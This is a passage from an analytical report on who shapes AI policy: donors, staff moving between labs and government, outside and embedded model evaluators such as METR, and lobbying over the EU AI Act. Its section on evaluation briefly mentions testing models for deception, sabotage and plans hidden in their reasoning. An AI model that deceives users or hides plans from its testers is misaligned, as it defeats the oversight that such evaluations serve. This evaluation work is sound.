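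Tim Stretton of POGO, the watchdog group that counted the labs' lobbying expenses, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest in which the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description fits another programme better. Politico reported that in 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and IBM helped pay for AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed in Senate offices. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed the programme and helped raise the money. Two of the offices, Martin Heinrich's and Mike Rounds's, already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. The two senators could therefore hear from people with different backers, but none of those backers was a union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation.

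### A loan to the White House

The government can also borrow a think tank's staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies bring in specialists from universities and non-profits, who usually stay on their employers' payroll. (The Examiner says the act also covers fellows in Congress, which is doubtful because Congress wrote it mainly for agencies.) The newspaper obtained records of one such staff loan through a freedom of information request.

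Matheny was CSET's founding director before he went to RAND. Between March 2021 and June 2022 he held senior posts in the Biden White House, where he used the act to hire Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Moskovitz, whose foundation funded CSET, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export limits.

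Senator Ted Cruz argued in letters to federal agencies in 2024 that such loans let large AI companies shape policy from inside the government. The records partly support him, because they link a donor with a financial interest in AI to an official who wrote AI policy. But they also weaken Cruz's case, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits. Open Philanthropy therefore didn't pay for his time in the White House, though it had funded the institution that employed him beforehand. Anthropic's letter is also poor evidence that the company had asked for the policy, since the company was defending limits that already existed.

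Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He noted that Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. National security officials had their own reasons to keep advanced chips from China, so the policy is at least as consistent with state dominance as with capture. The Trump administration rescinded the chip rule despite Anthropic's letter.

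The case is better evidence of concentration than of capture. Matheny founded a think tank with Open Philanthropy's money and hired from it while he was in the White House. He then took over RAND, where the same funder let him decide how to spend at least $27 million. He also once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023, he told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming executive action. The head of a think tank has reason to exaggerate its influence, but his staff were in a position to know whether the claim was true.

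### Moves between government, labs and investors

Staff have moved in both directions between the labs and the government AI institutes. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in April 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. He has since co-founded an organisation called Resolution. An institute that tests frontier models can hardly avoid hiring people who have built them. The risk is that officials treat possible future employers leniently. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would have to examine the decisions officials made before they moved.

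People also move between funders and the groups they fund. In July 2026 Caleb Watney became head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, where he oversees American AI grants. He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient supported early on (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He knows what a think tank needs, but he'll also be judging applications from former colleagues and competitors.

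*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the progressive watchdog group Revolving Door Project, counts over 100 senior Biden administration officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that these hires help the industry obtain weak regulation and government contracts. The Revolving Door Project expects many of these officials to return to power under the next Democratic president.

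The count defines the industry broadly, including investment firms that back AI start-ups and consultancies with AI clients, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The group searched only for officials who had gone to AI companies. Without figures for how many senior officials left in total, or how many joined banks and law firms, the count cannot show whether AI companies hired an unusual share. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have forced some career officials out, but argues that they could have found work elsewhere.

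Companies also hire people to gain access to the administration in power. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta recruited Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, partly because she could get along with his technology advisers. Anthropic had made no similar hire. David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture and complained that it kept Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for "the old Biden AI agenda", according to Digital Journal. Sacks is a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, and Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering AI policy to benefit the industry.

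### The charge against industry-friendly Democrats

*Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy* (Clarke, 2026), published by the Revolving Door Project on 28 October 2026, profiles Jay Carney, who was President Obama's press secretary and then a senior vice president at Amazon. He now runs policy and communications at SV Angel, a venture capital firm. This career would give him Democratic contacts and a financial reason to use them. A job history can't show what he asked for, whom he persuaded or whether he would have held different views in a different job.

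Other people connect the party to the industry while still working for the party. Helen Milby raises money for the New Democrats, a centrist group in the House. She also advises the Chamber of Progress, which technology companies support, and runs a non-profit that introduces technology executives to members of Congress. *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026) describes all three roles. A member who wants Milby's help with fundraising has some reason to attend her events, even if nobody mentions a bill.

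Opponents of these ties have organised too. In January 2026 eleven groups, including the Revolving Door Project, wrote to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, about his party's new AI commission. They said its leaders had deep ties to large technology companies, Axios reported. In July former Obama and Biden officials started the American Innovation Policy Forum to develop a centre-left position on AI before the 2028 election. They plan to hold listening sessions around the country, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). The sessions could widen the range of people Democrats hear from, although the former officials will still choose what to report back to Washington.

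### The charge against groups linked to Anthropic

Conservative critics make a similar accusation against organisations that warn about AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the *Washington Examiner* on 17 September 2026, reported that allies of Anthropic back several of these organisations. Three days earlier, Bass (2026) had made the accusation at greater length on social media and called for a congressional investigation.

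In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Bass puts their value at over $7.7 billion some 16 months later. The charity's money reaches METR, which tests AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to cover AI in established newsrooms. Bass argues that these organisations can't let Anthropic fail, and that warnings about AI get louder as the company grows and create demand for the regulation it wants.

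By giving away his shares, Moskovitz gave up any personal profit from them, but he also tied his charity's budget to Anthropic's share price. At Bass's valuation, the shares would cover nearly four years of Coefficient's giving at this year's expected rate of $2 billion. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth.

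Bass goes too far in saying that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", since a foundation that owns shares in a company is not the company. His theory is also hard to test, because he could explain a grantee's reassurances about Anthropic's models as protecting the investment and its warnings as building demand for regulation. Evidence that a grantee had buried a damaging finding about Anthropic, or lost its funding after publishing one, would be much more persuasive.

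The organisations deny taking instructions. In an earlier *Examiner* article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Cillian Crosson, who runs the Tarbell Center, said that funders have no say over what its fellows write, and that the fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy". NBC, whose fellow is paid by Tarbell, disclosed in its coverage that the Future of Life Institute also funds the centre. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and pointed out that it works on many of the same issues as the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues. One would expect such denials whether or not they were true, so the grantees' behaviour is better evidence.

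### Grantees who turn on a lab

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety signed the statement and titled its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Irving also signed, as did Max Tegmark, founder and chair of the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI.

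The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both attacked Anthropic just as its investors stood to gain most, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of a single network. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan attack on AI safety groups, names both among the "front groups" of a set of donors centred on Moskovitz, but fronts for Anthropic's investors would be unlikely to attack the company at that point. The chairman of one of Tarbell's funders also publicly opposes Anthropic.

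The statement doesn't settle the matter, because a group with many donors risks little by criticising a company that one of them partly owns. Groups that depend on Coefficient for nearly all their funding may behave differently. The signatories also criticised a lab rather than their funders. Criticism of funders is rarer, though Transformer published its article on the AI safety field's insularity while Coefficient was its main funder. The article quoted an attack on grantmakers associated with Anthropic's leaders.

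Donors rarely need to give instructions, because they can choose groups that already agree with them, as companies do when they fund sympathetic academics. Groups that disagree will apply elsewhere or close. Agreement between groups that share a funder is therefore weaker evidence that they are right, though shared funding is a poor reason to assume that any one of them is wrong.

Officials who want advice unconnected to Anthropic will struggle to get it by switching to groups with different funders. Lucas notes that the Ford Foundation bought $5 million of Anthropic shares in March 2024, and that the Omidyar Network announced that year that it had bought about 50,000 shares. Both fund the Collective Intelligence Project, one of three groups that gave Anthropic feedback on its election safeguards. Smith expects the two main channels for new AI philanthropy to be the OpenAI Foundation, which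 is tied to a different lab, and Coefficient, which Smith describes as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

The sums will soon be far larger. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away shares worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5 percent of its stock into a public benefit fund. At the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, that fund would hold about $75 billion. Only a fraction of this money is likely to go to AI policy, but even 1 percent of the founders' pledge would be more than ten times what CSET received from Open Philanthropy in its first three years. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, grant records could show whether the groups that signed the statement against Anthropic receive any of the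 money.

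## Who produces the technical evidence: research output and access to models

Donors can pay for analysts, but they can't buy access to unreleased models. The companies that train frontier models also run many of the experiments on them, decide which results to publish and choose which outsiders may check the rest. Companies build nearly all the prominent models but write a small minority of the papers, so how dominant they look depends on which is counted.

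### Models, computing power and papers

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities made one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose staff hand-pick models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. A small model that a university team built to study hospital records would rarely qualify, so the figure is much better evidence of who builds large systems than of who understands their effects.

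Large AI systems need many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on top speed, which only roughly matches how useful the chip is in practice. The ownership figures are also partly guesswork. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI combines the company's disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending.

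Cloud companies rent out many of their chips, so chip ownership doesn't show who trains frontier models. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half. A government with enough money could therefore rent the machines for large experiments, but it couldn't test a model that the developer keeps to itself.

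Among AI papers published in English in 2024 whose authors' institutions are known, universities wrote 68 percent and companies wrote 11.5 percent. In Stanford HAI's lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, companies produced 19 of the papers from 2022 and six of those from 2024.

The count of six is too low because the ranking counts joint work with universities separately. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, and Microsoft contributed to five. The order may also change, since recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

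Even so, companies may be publishing less of what they discover rather than discovering less, and a count of papers can't distinguish the two. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of the datasets used to train them.

### What company researchers study and neglect

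*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines which safety questions researchers choose. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a public database, and the rest from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

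A language model picked out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half the paper's citations.

Counted this way, the universities wrote 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527. But the company papers received 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the university papers averaged 22. For papers on safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

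The companies' most influential safety work was about alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) and testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight risks and settings that matter once a model is in use. They found them in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers, and concluded that the companies "severely neglect" these subjects.

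Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives a more mixed picture:

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False answers and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4 | 5 |
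| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies lag well behind universities on medicine and misinformation, but they write about accuracy twice as often. The reason may be commercial, since customers notice wrong answers and broken code. That doesn't explain why university researchers, who don't sell chatbots, write just as little about persuasion. They may lack the data. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports from their products, so a psychologist studying whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent usually can't see what the teenagers typed.

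The study also missed some relevant evidence. Its searches for medical settings used terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so a paper about medical advice to patients might not have matched. The researchers left out system cards, the reports published alongside new models in which developers describe some of their safety tests. The data also lacked about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper, which would have raised the company's total by almost three-quarters. Companies therefore have more influence than the study suggests, and they may also give more attention to some neglected risks.

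An author's employer also doesn't reliably show who paid for the work. A professor whose laboratory runs on a company's money or computing power counts as a university researcher, although many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw such support as a way for companies to gain influence. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between company and university researchers, but noticed that people constantly move between the two groups. Their funders included the Omidyar Network, which has bought Anthropic shares, though they still criticised Anthropic.

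The main consequence for policy is that officials who look up the best-known safety research will find much about how a model behaves in a laboratory and very little about how it affects its users.

### Testing from outside

Anyone can prompt a released model and publish its responses without asking permission. This shows how the public version behaves, but not always how the model behaves in products built by other businesses, which may lack the safeguards in the developer's own app. Outside testers also can't examine models that the company uses internally but hasn't released.

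Outside evidence can still be better than the company's own. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

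METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

### Testing before release

Developers also give selected testers access to models before public release. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given testers early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. It listed its outside testers as the American and British government institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's hacking, laboratory planning, deception and ability to work alone for long periods.

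Early versions of a model let a tester see how a tendency changes during training. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage in July 2026, it compared the model with earlier models and pre-release versions, according to its *Scheming research*. Someone with only the finished product couldn't tell whether training had removed a habit of deceiving users or the model had never had one. Testing early versions also leaves the company time to fix a problem.

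Some evaluators get considerably more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR a month's access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning, which can reveal a plan that is hidden in the final answer.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The problem is worst when a few days of testing reveal no dangerous ability, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have needed more time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but leaves open what counts as appropriate.

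### Testing from inside

An evaluator working inside a company can study the organisation as well as the model. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

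METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three. One important piece of evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

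In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out that METR learned when an unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees. People who follow only product launches would not know that the model existed or that it was helping to build the next one.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

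METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

Readers have to take much of this evidence on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which evaluators cannot always do.

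### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

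| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access for six people | Work within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | May require narrow redactions | May redact confidential information and request delays |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't block publication, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives equal weight to the company's power to require redactions. Both points matter, and how much METR can tell the public depends on what counts as a narrow redaction. The November assessment is an imperfect guide to this, because METR began it two months before the new arrangement.

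OpenAI's terms have different weaknesses. With an agreed scope, everyone knows in advance what the assessor will examine, but the company can also keep an awkward subject off the list. Delaying a study of general trends may do no harm, but if a warning about a particular model is delayed by a few weeks, customers could already be using that model.

Both companies chose their own testers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with the AI company Hugging Face. It gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. Tests are hard to repeat when only one team may see the data, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

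Evaluators differ in how they are funded. METR, which relies on donations, took no money from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture's evaluators receive money from the company they evaluate. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

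The sums involved in evaluation are very unequal. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in AI as well as in its evaluation fee.

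### What governments can see

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also test models by agreement and cannot require developers to take part. In June 2026, American officials used other powers to restrict two Anthropic models, and OpenAI limited a launch at their request. Those decisions changed who could use the models, but they don't show that a government tester had found something the developer had missed.

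The best-documented disagreements with a company's account of its own models therefore come from METR, a private organisation. In April 2026, the newsletter Transformer ran the headline *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The same issue reported that Chris Fall was about to become CAISI's new director. An institute that changes leaders and loses senior staff to the labs will struggle to build knowledge that the labs don't already have.

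Public bodies also draw on the evaluators' expertise. METR works with the UK AI Security Institute, belongs to a NIST consortium, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It now also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR misjudges a test, two leading labs and several governments could repeat its mistake.

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess.

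Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the missing passages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could accelerate the race that worries the committee. But Byrne was asking on behalf of a committee, which might have agreed to read the passages in private. Anthropic decided who could read them, and a few employees of an American non-profit now know something about the pace of AI development that a committee of elected legislators may not know.

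White also wrote that Anthropic looks forward to continuing its work with the AI Security Institute. Reports in September had suggested that the institute would no longer be able to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter confirms that some cooperation continues but does not specify whether it includes unreleased models.

### Does access make testers dependent?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the comparison fails because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, METR has too few people, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted lab staff. Gyges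 argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

This is a convincing argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a less convincing one for predicting that METR will flatter the company that gives it access. In May 2026 METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and arithmetic, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. In November METR questioned whether Anthropic had recognised its own warning threshold in time. METR would probably have been less critical if it had feared losing access.

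However, METR agreed both times that the overall risk was low, so Anthropic lost little by accepting the criticism. A much harder test would come if METR judged a model too dangerous to release when a launch worth billions of dollars was imminent. Anthropic could then narrow the next assessment or decline individual requests for data, as it was free to do during the autumn. Donors who hold Anthropic shares would also stand to lose money.

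Embedded testing weakens the labs' monopoly on knowledge, because a second organisation can now say when a company's public account is incomplete. But it only slightly broadens the group of people with that knowledge, and the evaluators mostly ask the questions that company researchers already ask: how capable a model is, whether it deceives people and whether its safeguards hold. Nobody would learn how chatbots affect patients, borrowers or teenagers from better access to Anthropic's training data.

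Strauss and colleagues propose a system that would give outsiders access to company data without an invitation. University researchers would get limited samples of data from AI products in use, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In exchange, companies would receive some legal protection, since their records might otherwise help people sue them, but this could shield a company from people it had harmed. Strauss and colleagues designed the system for products already on the market, but a regulator with a similar right to research records could have read what Anthropic removed and told Byrne's committee whether the removed material supported METR's conclusions.

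## European rules traced from draft to text

Britain's AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has stronger powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, it can demand documents and test models itself, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

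Companies, governments and campaigners argued for years about what the AI Act should require. EU institutions publish many of their drafts and journalists have obtained others, so outsiders can sometimes compare what each side asked for with what the law now says.

### How process tracing works

Political scientists call this kind of comparison process tracing. A researcher puts the drafts of a rule in order, adds every dated letter, submission and meeting, and looks for changes that follow a request. The harder step is to ask whether a change would have happened without the request.

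Some tests can rule out an explanation but can't confirm it. If an exemption appeared in a draft before a company first asked for it, the company's request can't have caused it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible. Even if the request came first, that is only weak evidence of influence, since other groups may have asked for the same thing. A smoking-gun test relies on evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false, such as a draft that repeats a company's sentence along with its spelling mistake. Influence seldom leaves such traces, so not finding them doesn't rule it out.

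A copied mistake can be much stronger evidence that a company influenced a rule than a match between the rule and the company's request. In an invented example, a rule matches the request in 80 percent of cases where the company had influence and in 60 percent of cases where it had none. Finding a match then multiplies the odds of influence by 80/60, or about 1.3. If a copied mistake appears in 10 percent of the first group and 0.1 percent of the second, finding one multiplies the odds by 100. Much of the published evidence about European AI rules is of the weaker kind.

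### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use. It classed software that ranked job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not spam filters. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 fitted this scheme badly because they had no single use. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on such models, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the Parliament's research service.

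In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although people could use it in risky ways. *Time* magazine published the paper the following June. OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. In December 2022, the Council nevertheless agreed to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, Parliament instead gave "foundation models" their own duties, which OpenAI told *Time* it supported.

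The order of events is consistent with OpenAI having influenced Parliament. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave legislators a separate reason to reconsider such models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes years of direct pressure, covert groups and industry-funded experts, followed by a late push from the US government. The report is good evidence that American companies tried hard to change the Act, but weaker evidence of how much they changed it.

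Civil society groups wanted binding duties for model developers. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and dozens of other signatories argued that developers should not be able to escape responsibility by attaching a disclaimer to a general-purpose model. Two months later, more than 150 executives from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens complained in an open letter that Parliament's draft would harm Europe's competitiveness. They thought legislators had ignored what businesses knew about the technology and its costs, and asked for broad principles that a specialist body could adapt.

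The last big dispute came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no penalties at first. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, also wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Birhane and colleagues note that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the campaign group LobbyControl said the German start-up Aleph Alpha had enjoyed privileged access to the country's government.

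Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

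| Who | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General-purpose models kept out of the high-risk category | This, with separate duties |
| Mistral | Rules for uses of AI only | Rules for models too, with exemptions for open-source ones |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | Binding duties, a code to explain them, and fines from August 2026 |
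| AI Now Institute and its co-signatories | Binding duties on model developers | These, but the strictest apply only to the largest models |
| The 150 executives | Broad principles in place of detailed duties | Detailed duties |

Companies did better on systems with a specific use. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in November 2023 that the EU institutions had already agreed to let companies assess for themselves whether a system was high-risk.

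Mistral may have persuaded the French government, or the government may have wanted a national AI champion regardless of what Mistral said. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) puts large technology companies and major member states on the same side, which is consistent with both explanations. France did not get what it wanted, and days after the deal President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. Three of the EU's largest governments and their best-known AI start-ups had pushed for self-regulation and lost, which counts against any simple theory that industry wrote the law.

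### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail about general-purpose models to a code of practice. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet their duties, or refuse to sign it and show this another way. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen Commission-appointed experts drafted the code from September 2024, while about 1,000 participants commented through plenary sessions and workshops.

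Five of the experts chaired working groups. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. The eight vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a British institute that has received money from Open Philanthropy.

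Model developers could comment like everyone else and also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that developers were the ones who would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders, studied lobby papers and concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages". Both points are fair, since the chairs needed to know whether a test was practical, and other participants couldn't answer arguments made in workshops they didn't attend.

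The biggest change concerned fundamental rights. The second draft, from December 2024, required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, and kept four required risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes large technology companies fighting "tooth and nail" against rules for the most advanced models, and Meta publicly criticised the draft code in February 2025. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but it probably came too late to explain the March draft.

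The final code, published in July 2025, requires developers to address the same four risks. It also requires them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but lets them decide which of those are systemic. Birhane and colleagues' claim that the drafters diluted the code until human rights protections were optional therefore fits the third draft better than the final code.

Meta complained before the change, but expert consensus explains the March draft about as well as company pressure does. The Act defines a systemic risk partly as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A small program for sorting CVs can discriminate as badly as a huge model, so an expert could in good faith leave discrimination off the list. Rights groups could reply that the same definition refers to large-scale harm to fundamental rights. The four remaining risks are also close to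 the priorities of AI safety researchers, and several of the chairs and vice-chairs worked in that field.

Outside testing separates the two explanations better, because safety researchers wanted it and companies resisted it. CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, objected that legislators had never agreed to compulsory outside assessment. The final code still requires independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but companies won exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

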